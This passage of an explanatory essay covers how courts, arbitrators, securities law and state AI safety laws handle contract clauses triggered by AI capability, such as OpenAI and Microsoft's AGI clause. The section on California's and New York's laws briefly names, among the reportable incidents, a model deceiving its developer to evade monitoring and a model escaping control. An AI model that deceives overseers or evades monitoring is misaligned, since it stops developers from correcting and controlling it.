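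Satisfaction clauses, which make payment depend on one party's approval, raise a similar problem. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), a man agreed to pay for a portrait of his dead daughter only if he was satisfied with it. He disliked it, and Michigan's highest court held that he owed nothing. In *Morin v. Baystone* (1983), General Motors rejected a factory's aluminium walls because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. The contract left the decision to the owner, but a federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied, because it doubted that the builder had meant to make its payment depend on General Motors' taste.

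The Restatement prefers the reasonable-person standard wherever a court can apply it in practice. An AI licence is more like the factory contract than the portrait contract, since both companies care about what the model can do. A court could easily say what would satisfy a reasonable person if the clause named a test. If the clause instead referred to "human-level ability", the court might decide that it couldn't apply that standard and ask only whether the board was honest.

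English courts pay more attention to how a party reached its decision. In *Braganza v. BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer had disappeared from a BP tanker, and his contract denied death benefits if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two that BP could not rely on that opinion. BP had to consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones and reach a conclusion that a reasonable decision-maker could have reached. An English court might therefore reject a board's sincere declaration of AGI if the board had never looked at the failed tests. But BP was deciding about an employee, and judges may demand less of one large company dealing with another.

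### Consent that the counterparty may not unreasonably withhold

If the board needs the counterparty's consent, the counterparty has a veto, which drafters usually limit by saying that consent may not be unreasonably withheld. Much of the law on unreasonably withheld consent comes from leases. In *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana* (1985), a landlord refused to accept a new tenant unless the rent went up. California's Supreme Court held that refusing consent just to get more rent was not commercially reasonable, although a landlord could refuse because of the new tenant's finances.

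By analogy, a counterparty could refuse consent because the model had failed a test or the developer had withheld results, but not merely because it would lose a $40 billion licence. When a milestone is vague, however, the counterparty can nearly always find a technical objection, and the developer would usually have to prove it unreasonable. Vague wording, which protects a board that decides alone, therefore protects the counterparty when its consent is required.

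A developer also takes a risk if it declares the milestone without asking for the other party's consent. The hotel seller in *AB Stable* closed hotels without the buyer's consent and lost its case, even though the contract did not let the buyer refuse such changes unreasonably.

### A board that interprets its own contract

A board's honest judgment about the facts may bind the other party, but its reading of the contract usually doesn't. Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug company Kiromic, held options to buy its shares under three agreements. Kiromic argued that the last agreement had cancelled the other two, which covered about a million shares. The last agreement also sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of Kiromic's board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee's three directors decided for the company and gave no reasons. A week after learning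 of this, the trial court dismissed Terrell's lawsuit.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Traynor agreed that the committee should decide first, but held that the trial court then had to interpret the agreements for itself. Kiromic had conceded that, under its view, a court could not intervene even if the committee's reading contradicted clear Delaware law. Traynor objected that this would let directors with a conflict of interest favour the company in bad faith without consequences.

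The committee's decision would have carried more weight if it had favoured Terrell. Traynor noted that Kiromic would have been "hard pressed" to challenge such a ruling. Similarly, a developer whose board found that a burdensome milestone had been met could hardly ask a court to overrule its own board.

*Terrell* narrows the protection that a vague definition gives a developer's board. Suppose OpenAI's board had declared AGI under the 2019 wording by reading "work" as work done on a computer. A court following *Terrell* would decide for itself what "work" meant, and might defer to the board only on how well the model did that work. The board would be safer under a contract that defined AGI as whatever the board determined it to be in good faith, because a court would have little to interpret.

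### Experts and arbitrators

An outside panel may act as an arbitrator, with powers like a judge's, or as an expert with a narrower task. In *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (Laster, 2018), this difference affected what evidence the decision-maker could see.

Informa had bought Penton for about $1.5 billion and disagreed with the seller about how to allocate $40 million of tax deductions. Informa owed the seller about $600,000 under its own method and about $16 million under the seller's. The contract appointed an accounting firm to decide such disputes "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted to show the firm term sheets from the negotiations.

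Laster held that an expert has only the powers the contract gives it, and that this firm could neither interpret the contract nor look at the term sheets. An arbitrator could have decided whether to consider them. Each side could submit one presentation and one written reply, and the firm could hear no testimony. A panel judging an AI milestone under the same rules could not question the engineers who trained the model.

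Strine (2017), in *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Westinghouse Electric Company LLC*, treated a quick procedure as evidence that the expert's task was narrow. Westinghouse had bought a builder of nuclear plants for an initial price of zero, which the parties would adjust if the builder's working capital differed from a target. Westinghouse then demanded nearly $2 billion, mostly by arguing that the seller's past accounts had broken accounting rules. The expert, an auditor, was supposed to settle the adjustment within 30 days, based on written submissions.

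Strine held that the auditor could not consider Westinghouse's arguments about the past accounts. The contract barred almost all claims of that kind after the sale. The parties could risk such a hurried process only because they had limited it to a narrow question. If an AI contract gave a panel 30 days to decide from written submissions, a court might similarly doubt that the parties wanted the panel to decide what AGI means when tens of billions of dollars were at stake.

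Courts seldom disturb an expert's factual findings. Traynor quotes an earlier ruling that the parties are "stuck with what they bargained for" unless one of them acted improperly, for example by intentionally giving the expert false information. That exception would help a counterparty if the developer gave a panel invented test results. It would probably also apply if the developer submitted an old model and claimed it was the newest.

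Traynor (2026) explains in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* that an arbitrator can decide whether a party acted in bad faith. Stillfront bought the games company Kixeye for $90 million and promised up to $30 million more if adjusted earnings passed $15 million, but it reported only about $6.7 million. The sellers alleged that Stillfront had cut marketing in bad faith to avoid the payment, and wanted a court to hear the claim. But they had told the trial court that the contract called for arbitration, and the Supreme Court held them to that statement.

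An accountant from the firm BDO therefore decided whether Stillfront had acted in bad faith. He ordered Stillfront to produce documents, which ran to more than 10,000 pages, and held a one-day hearing without witnesses. He found too little evidence of bad faith and awarded the sellers nothing. They objected that, during the arbitration, Stillfront's lawyers had discussed hiring BDO for an unrelated case. The Supreme Court upheld the award, because a challenger has to show an undisclosed relationship that is "powerfully suggestive of bias". Many people qualified to judge an AI model have worked for or advised one of the few companies that build the largest ones. Under this standard, ordinary professional contacts would not disqualify them.

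The result may also depend on which state's law applies. Laster cites a survey that found only 24 states still distinguished experts from arbitrators. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) advises drafters to specify whether they want an expert or an arbitrator, who decides whether a dispute falls within that person's authority, and which terms that person may interpret.

### Interpreting "AGI" or measuring a model

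Suppose again that computer work accounts for 60% of all wages, and that a panel finds a model outperforms professionals at 70% of that work and at no physical work. The model then outperforms people at 42% of work overall. Even if the panel's measurements are perfect, whether the model meets the 2019 definition depends on whether "work" includes physical jobs.

A recent Delaware case addressed who decides a dispute over an earnout. The software company 1WorldSync owed an earnout based on growth in "annual recurring revenue". The seller complained that 1WorldSync had discounted revenue from products sold as add-ons or through free basic versions. The contract sent disputes about the calculation to an accounting firm, and 1WorldSync argued that this was such a dispute. In April 2026, the judge allowed the seller's lawsuit to continue (*Second Run, LLC v. 1WorldSync, Inc*, Miller, 2026). Pierson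 Ferdinand's *Calculation Or Interpretation* (2026) explains that the judge found the definition of annual recurring revenue ambiguous because it neither distinguished between types of sales nor ruled out doing so. The accounting firm did not have the authority to resolve that ambiguity.

"AGI" is far more ambiguous than "annual recurring revenue". Under the reasoning in *Second Run*, a panel acting as an expert would have to wait for a court to define AGI before applying that definition, so the judge would probably decide the outcome and the panel would supply the figures.

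The division between court and panel is sometimes less strict. In the *Georgia Security* decision of August 2026, Laster let an accountant interpret terms closely tied to its calculation, but reserved for the court the decision about which months of revenue counted. He cited a ruling that an expert is more likely to have authority over a term if it is close to the expert's field. A panel of economists might therefore be allowed to interpret "economically valuable work", while machine-learning researchers would have a better claim to interpret "highly autonomous". Neither group has special expertise in what OpenAI and Microsoft meant in 2019.

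Splitting a dispute this way can be slow. The buyer in *Georgia Security* reported its revenue figure in February 2024, and in August 2026 the court was still deciding which questions the accountant should resolve. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. Full arbitration avoids the split because the panel both defines AGI and measures the model, but the losing side then has almost no way to correct a bad definition.

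### The panel of October 2025

The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It therefore protected Microsoft against a false declaration, but it could not act if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it.

This arrangement made sense for Microsoft, which kept its revenue share and exclusive licence as long as OpenAI did not declare that the milestone had been reached. The one clear disadvantage for Microsoft was that the limits on computing power also stayed in force, but in 2025 those limits were too high to matter much.

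A failure by OpenAI to declare the milestone mattered more to people outside the contract than to Microsoft. Rival cloud companies could have sold OpenAI's models once Microsoft's exclusivity ended, and anyone who took OpenAI's mission seriously had an interest in when the limit on the licence took effect. None of them could ask the panel for a ruling. The panel would have been nearly useless to Microsoft as well if the trigger had imposed a burden on OpenAI, because OpenAI could have avoided the burden by never declaring the milestone.

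The companies never published who would sit on the panel. If each had appointed one expert and those two had chosen a third, the third would probably have decided any close case. A panel chosen by OpenAI alone would have given Microsoft much less protection, even if its members had no financial ties to OpenAI.

They did not publish the standard of review either, so "verifying" a declaration could mean deciding afresh whether the model was AGI, or only checking that OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable. Most experts might disagree with a declaration and still think it reasonable. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have tried again after a rejection. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, three attempts would have given it a 66% chance of at least one success. The actual chance could be lower because the same experts would not judge each attempt independently, or higher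 because OpenAI's models would have improved between attempts.

The companies also did not disclose what the panel could examine. A panel that saw only the results OpenAI selected would have had trouble finding the weaknesses OpenAI left out. In *Georgia Security*, the buyer reported revenue about $163,000 below the level that would trigger an earnout. The seller alleges that documents from a sample of eleven customer accounts showed at least $215,000 in revenue that the buyer had failed to count. The panel would have needed comparable access to an AI model, such as the full test records and the right to run the model itself.

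OpenAI's announcement described the panel's members as experts but did not explain their legal role. If Delaware law applied and the contract did not make them arbitrators, either company might have asked a court to decide what AGI meant. The companies announced no AGI declaration before they amended the agreement in April 2026, so nobody found out how the panel would have worked.

### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

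A court can hear a claim that the developer has hidden that it reached a milestone, and can order the developer to hand over its records. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they may both prefer not to raise the question. In 2023 and 2024, for example, OpenAI had not declared AGI, and Microsoft had no reason to argue that its own licence had ended.

In a complaint filed in a California state court in February 2024, Musk, who was not a party to the licence, alleged that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before, was already AGI. He asked the court to rule that it therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He cited GPT-4's exam results and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had described the model as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. He also alleged that OpenAI's new board, formed after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, had a reason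 to delay a finding of AGI so that Microsoft could keep its licence.

Musk accused OpenAI of silence, which neither company had an obvious interest in challenging. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the other defendants maintained he had sued to help his competing company, xAI. The claim about GPT-4 looks weak under the 2019 wording, since the model mostly responded to prompts and could not do most jobs without supervision.

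Musk withdrew the state lawsuit in June 2024 and sued in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, the case was mainly about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust created by his donations. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit. The Information reported that AGI was always in the background of the trial but that the two sides hardly discussed it directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case".

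In May 2026 the advisory jury, whose findings did not bind the judge, found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jury did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, a question Musk had first asked more than two years earlier. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with several newer generations of models.

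## Legal penalties for overstating or understating capability

Musk could not enforce a licence he had not signed, but other outsiders can take legal action when an AI company misreports what its models can do. Investors can sue over false statements that cost them money, and federal and state officials can seek penalties. These claims raise the cost of a false report, usually more for overstating capability than for understating it.

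### What securities fraud requires

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material. The investor must also prove that they bought or sold shares in reliance on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Materiality is much easier to show than the large and lasting loss a court requires under a MAC clause.

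In the payoff model, the penalty K falls on any developer whose declaration fails, even if the developer was honest. A fraud claim depends on what the developer knew, so it can deter false declarations without deterring true ones. In the earlier example, a false declaration with a 30% chance of success was worth $1.5 billion on average after legal costs. Adding a 40% chance of paying investors $5 billion would turn that into an average loss of $500 million. A true declaration with a 50% chance of success would still be worth $6.5 billion on average. But $5 billion would be one of the largest securities settlements in American history, so few developers would expect to pay that much.

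Fraud is also hard to prove when the milestone is vague. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share prospectus is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about its basis, such as that it never asked a lawyer before saying it believed its conduct was lawful. A board that announced "we believe this model is AGI" would therefore be fairly safe from liability if it had studied the test results, and less safe otherwise.

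### Three cases over false AI claims

US authorities have punished companies for exaggerating their AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC alleged that each had told potential clients it would use AI to recommend investments, but that neither had developed the AI it promised (Davis Polk, *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update*, 2024). Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 (WilmerHale, *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers*, 2024).

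Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025) explains that Presto misled investors between November 2021 and May 2023. Presto did not disclose that, for part of that time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had installed. The SEC also found that Presto had claimed a later version removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still needed human help. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) reports that the January 2025 settlement included no payment.

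The provisions the SEC used against Presto cover misstatements in the sale of shares and inaccurate company reports (Ropes & Gray, 2025). Carelessness can be enough to violate either, so the SEC did not have to show that Presto meant to deceive anyone.

The third case is a criminal one against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to buy goods from any online shop with one tap. CBS News reported that he raised $40 million on the strength of its AI. Prosecutors allege that call-centre workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. A grand jury indicted him in 2025 for securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. No plea or verdict appears to have been reported.

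In all three cases, company records could show whether the AI existed and did the work, so the authorities did not have to decide how intelligent a system was. They could deal with an invented benchmark score in the same way, but they would find much less to prove false in a premature announcement of AGI. The two advisers' combined fines of $400,000 were also tiny by the standards of a large AI contract, equal to 0.002% of a $20 billion payoff jump. The threat of prison probably matters more than fines to the people who would sign a false declaration.

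### When silence is unlawful

Companies often understate their capability by saying nothing, which American securities law mostly permits. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when another rule required the disclosure. Half-truths do violate it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake telling his parents that he had dessert.

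By that standard, a developer can decline to discuss its unreleased models, but it risks liability if it tells investors that "our products remain well below human level" when it has an unreleased model well above that level.

The closest precedent for a hidden breakthrough comes from mining. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole in Ontario and found signs of a rich deposit of copper and zinc. It kept the find secret while it bought the surrounding land. When rumours spread, it played them down in a press release on April 12, 1964. Four days later it announced a discovery of at least 25 million tons of ore. Several insiders had bought shares in the meantime.

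In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a legitimate business reason to keep its ore discovery secret, but held that insiders had to disclose the discovery or stop trading. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the company's press release dismissing rumours of the discovery was misleading, and the trial court found that it was. An AI developer could likewise keep a breakthrough secret while it signed contracts for computing power. But it could not safely dismiss accurate rumours, and it would face liability if it bought back its employees' shares before telling them about the breakthrough.

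In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a company that had denied being in merger talks while the talks were under way. It held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so a 10% chance of a milestone that would double a company's value could be material. The court also treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence, so a developer can lawfully give that answer when asked about AGI. Investors learn little from it as long as the developer gives it every time, including when it has nothing to hide.

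A contract can protect a counterparty more than securities law does. If the developer promises to report within ten days any model that scores above 80 on a named test, staying silent after a score of 85 is a breach, and the counterparty doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Loan agreements often go further and require the borrower to certify every quarter that it has not defaulted. If a developer had to certify regularly that no model had reached the milestone, staying silent would breach the contract, and a knowingly false certificate could support a fraud claim. Without such a promise, the counterparty would usually have to prove a half-truth or active concealment, such as the false assurance that Johnson & Johnson's chief executive gave Auris.

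### What a public share offering adds

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, called an S-1 for most first offerings. Investors who buy those shares can sue over a material error in it without proving that the company knew of the error. They can also sue if it omits anything that SEC rules require. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute", but directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully.

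In its S-1, filed publicly on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk warnings run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

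The length of the risk section in Anthropic's S-1 is weak evidence of how much danger the company expects, because a company can be sued over a risk it left out but rarely over one it included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger. He also read it as saying that the business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that tells investors this has a reason to sound close to building such AI, but it also has reason to be careful about how close it claims to be, because it is liable for errors.

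A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Investors sued Facebook for warning that misuse of its users' data could harm the business when, they alleged, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal a year later without deciding the question. A developer would face the same complaint if its prospectus warned that AGI "could" end a valuable licence after its board had privately concluded that a model qualified as AGI.

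A listed company must publish quarterly and annual reports, and must report some events, including the early end of a major contract, within four business days. If a capability trigger ended such a contract, investors would probably learn of it from one of these four-day reports. No SEC form has an item on whether a company has built AGI. A listed company must also file its most important contracts, but it can black out some terms, as in the public copy of Amazon's agreement with OpenAI.

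OpenAI is still private, but Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, expects it to go public in 2027. Investors in a private company must generally each prove that they relied on a false statement, whereas courts presume reliance when shares trade on an efficient public market. This presumption makes it practical for thousands of investors to sue together, so exaggerating capability could cost OpenAI far more after it goes public.

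### California's and New York's safety laws

Two state laws directly regulate what the largest AI developers say about their models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year later. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of their duties, and all the penalties for false statements, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

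SB 53 forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its published safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same prohibitions.

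Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

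Neither law defines AGI or requires a company to announce it. A developer that denied having reached human level would break these laws only if the denial also misled people about catastrophic risk, for example by claiming that a model could not carry out cyberattacks when tests had shown it could. The prohibition also covers a developer that exaggerates this risk to make its model sound impressive.

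Both laws exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest statement must also be reasonable to qualify. A legislative analysis for the California Legislature shows that the exemption was added late, in the same set of changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. An extra $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer from hiding a milestone to avoid a $20 billion burden.

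A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, and to New York within 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. High capability alone would not be an incident, even if a model outperformed every lawyer and programmer.

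The laws may still bring a hidden model to a regulator's attention, because large developers must regularly send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so a counterparty that suspects its partner of hiding a milestone could not get them that way.

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a threshold. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that a high cybersecurity rating did not trigger those safeguards by itself, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Since developers write their own frameworks, a vague threshold can protect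 them under SB 53 much as a vague milestone does in a contract.

SB 53's limits do not restrict other laws. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance in the lawsuit (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The lawsuit is about safety claims and does not directly bear on whether a model has reached AGI.

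### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from this protection, which could exclude some outside specialists who test models.

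New York dropped the whistleblower section from its original law when it amended the law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Who is harmed and who can sue

Overstated capability usually harms investors who paid too much and a counterparty that lost its rights. Customers can discover the overstatement by using the product. The investors can sue, the SEC and prosecutors can act on their own, and the counterparty can seek remedies under its contract.

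Understatement leaves fewer people with a claim, because only actual buyers and sellers can sue under Rule 10b-5. Shareholders who sold too cheaply can sue if the company misled them, but people who decided not to buy cannot. The Supreme Court adopted this limit in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), where a company had to offer shares to its former customers at a bargain price. One customer alleged that the company had deliberately made its prospectus too gloomy so that the customers would decline and it could sell the shares to others for more. Under the same limit, holding a stake in OpenAI would not by itself give Microsoft a claim.

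The effect on the share price can matter more than whether the company overstated or understated its models' capability. Suppose a developer is worth $180 billion but appears to be worth $200 billion because it has hidden a model that would trigger a $20 billion burden. Although it understated its capability, people who buy its shares pay 11% too much, and they could sue if its statements misled them.

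Before regulators or counterparties could act, they would have to find out about the model, and often only employees could tell them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so an employee who knows that the company misled investors has a strong reason to come forward. An employee who knows only that the company hid a milestone from its counterparty is in a weaker position, because telling the counterparty would probably break a confidentiality agreement, and neither SB 53 nor the SEC's programme protects a report made only to another company.

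## What companies have reported when a threshold was near

Without help from an insider, outsiders can rarely prove that one company misreported a milestone. Misreporting by many companies is easier to detect, because unusually many of them will report figures just on the safe side of a threshold. Bank loans provide enough cases to check for this pattern.

### Borrowers just inside their limits

Loan agreements often contain covenants, some of which set financial limits such as a minimum net worth. If the borrower breaches a limit, the lender can demand early repayment, and banks often use that threat to renegotiate the loan and lend less. Such a covenant resembles a capability trigger that burdens the developer, because the borrower prepares the figures and loses money if they breach the limit.

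Accounting researchers have long suspected that managers near a limit in a loan agreement adjust their accounts to stay inside it, an idea they call the debt covenant hypothesis. *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) tested this on a larger and more representative sample than earlier studies had. The sample came from Dealscan, a database of private corporate loans that records the limits in each agreement. Dichev and Skinner focused on minimums for net worth and the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). For each loan and quarter, they measured how far the borrower's reported figure was from its limit, then counted the cases at each distance.

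Dichev and Skinner found unusually many cases just inside the limits in loan contracts and unusually few just outside. If borrowers ignored the limits, the number of cases should change smoothly from one side to the other. For example, of 1,000 quarterly reports very close to a limit, about 500 should be on each side. If 650 are inside and 350 outside, about 150 are probably inside because of the limit. Dichev and Skinner also found that lenders set the limits tightly, so borrowers often came close to them.

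The gap shows that borrowers respond to the limit, but not how. A company might delay recording a loss, which could be misreporting, or it might issue shares or borrow less, which actually makes it safer, as the lender wanted. An AI developer can likewise hide a model that has crossed a threshold or stop training just short of it, and a count of reported scores would look the same either way.

In *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the study and got similar results. They then changed the statistical test, the way of calculating each borrower's distance from its limit, and the width of the bands in which they counted cases. The finding mostly held, although it was sensitive to band width. A wide band mixes borrowers close to the limit with others that had no reason to worry, while a narrow band may contain too few cases to show anything.

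The pattern also held in newer data from 2000 to 2019. But Bordeman and Demerjian found no support for the hypothesis in the most common financial covenants. This seriously qualifies the best-known result, which may not describe the limits that most borrowers face. Borrowers might have less control over those figures, or researchers might measure them less accurately, which would make any gap harder to detect.

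Loan covenants are still the best evidence that companies change what they report, or what they do, when a contract penalises them for crossing a threshold. Companies do this even though auditors check their annual accounts. A developer with an unreleased model faces less scrutiny, so it probably has more freedom to avoid a threshold. If contracts based on test scores become common, researchers could look for the same gap in those scores.

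### How often earnouts pay

Buyers who owe earnouts also have a reason to miss a threshold, and sellers receive much less than the maximum. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports on 100 private-company acquisitions with earnouts that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, excluding drug and medical companies. Buyers had paid something in 59% of the deals, but only 21% of the total dollars they could have owed.

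SRS Acquiom represents sellers after a sale, including in disputes with buyers, so it has unusually good records of what buyers paid. It also has a commercial reason to emphasise how badly earnouts can go for sellers, and its sister company, Shareholder Representative Services, brought the lawsuit against Alexion over the abandoned drug. Its clients may not be typical of all sellers.

Payouts can be low even if buyers don't try to avoid paying. Suppose the seller thinks the business has a 60% chance of earning a $100 million payment and the buyer thinks it has a 20% chance. The seller values the earnout at $60 million, while the buyer expects it to cost $20 million, so both are happy to include it in the price. If buyers are right about such deals on average, they will pay about 20% of the maximum without avoiding anything. SRS Acquiom's 21% would fit that explanation, but it would also fit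 if the sellers were right and the buyers interfered.

Medical deals have a similar record. SRS Acquiom examined nearly 350 that had closed since 2008 and found that 22% of the milestones that had come due produced any payment, and that buyers paid 19% of the dollars. Many drugs fail in trials however hard the buyer tries, so the similar payout in other industries is poor evidence that buyers there deliberately avoided payment, although they may miss their milestones for different reasons.

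Among deals with at least some payment, the typical seller received 43 cents of each possible dollar when the upfront price was $50 million or less, and 67 cents when it was higher. If avoidance were the main cause of low payouts, larger deals should have paid out a smaller share, because buyers had more to gain by avoiding payment. But sellers in larger deals may also have had steadier businesses and better lawyers, so the difference doesn't show whether avoidance was the main cause.

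A count of near misses would be more useful, as it is for loans. If buyers were avoiding payment, many businesses would finish just below a revenue target and few just above it. Cyveillance's narrow miss could be part of such a pattern or an ordinary failure. SRS Acquiom's summary includes neither a count of near misses nor a rate of disputes. Even a dispute rate would be hard to interpret, because sellers don't sue over avoidance they never discover, and some sue over honest failures.

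Earnouts are nevertheless becoming more common. In SRS Acquiom's data, 24% of 2025 deals outside medicine and drugs included one, up from 17% in 2014–2022. For technology companies, the share rose from 14% to 22%. Sellers evidently still accept the risk, perhaps because the alternative is a lower price or no sale.

### OpenAI's unpublished paper

There is no comparable sample of AGI clauses. The best evidence of how a developer behaves under such a clause comes from OpenAI before April 2026, and much of it relies on anonymous sources.

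In June 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had written but not published a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which proposed a scale for describing how capable an AI system was. Wired's sources said that people inside OpenAI had cited the company's relationship with Microsoft as a reason for not publishing it. A scale that put existing models near the bottom would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI soon afterwards, and so weakened its position in negotiations.

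OpenAI denied that it had withheld the ideas for that reason and described the work as an early attempt at classification, not a scientific paper. Another explanation given to Wired was that the paper fell short of OpenAI's technical standards, which is a common reason for research organisations to abandon drafts.

Much of the scale was already public. According to enlightenedspectator, a Substack newsletter, OpenAI shared it with Bloomberg in July 2024. The levels were, in order, chatbots, "reasoners", agents, innovators and AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) reported that executives had told employees the company was at the first level and close to the second. A second-level system would solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Microsoft could have quoted that assessment in a dispute, so suppressing the paper would have hidden only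 part of what might hurt OpenAI, though a formal paper with detailed criteria would have been harder to disown than a remark to staff.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did publish a scale, and they put the chatbots of the time at its lowest level, "emerging". Google had no publicly known contract that depended on such a rating. This contrast fits the Microsoft explanation, but one published paper and one unpublished paper are very little evidence. Dated comments from OpenAI's internal reviewers would be better evidence. If the reviewers had rejected the unpublished paper's methods before anyone mentioned Microsoft, the technical explanation would be much more convincing.

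### A coding agent as a reason to declare

OpenAI executives also discussed using the clause by declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that was better than human programmers, according to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The discussion became public in 2025, while the two companies were negotiating OpenAI's reorganisation.

Such a declaration would have been weak under the 2019 definition, because programming is only one occupation. OpenAI might have argued that an agent able to write any software could soon automate many other jobs, but the definition covered only what a system itself does.

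A weak claim can still be useful as a threat, as the settlement example showed. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early, and Futurism reported that it feared a declaration in bad faith. Microsoft could have sued, but the case might have left its rights to OpenAI's models in doubt for years. The threat may have helped OpenAI in the negotiations that led to the October 2025 agreement. However, no account shows which concessions, if any, it produced, and executives discuss many options they never seriously intend to use.

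The sources also disagree about how Microsoft first viewed the clause. Futurism says some Microsoft executives never wanted it and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but accepted it because the company was far behind in AI. The Information reports that executives had few reservations in 2019, when the industry treated AGI as a fantasy. Both accounts could be true of different executives, or some executives may have remembered their objections as stronger once the clause had become expensive.

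### Altman and Nadella on AGI

In public, the two chief executives mostly made statements that matched their companies' interests. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", in a post quoted in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Nadella made his remark about benchmark hacking the following month. According to Futurism, Nadella's doubts stunned some people at OpenAI because Altman had once called him an "AGI believer".

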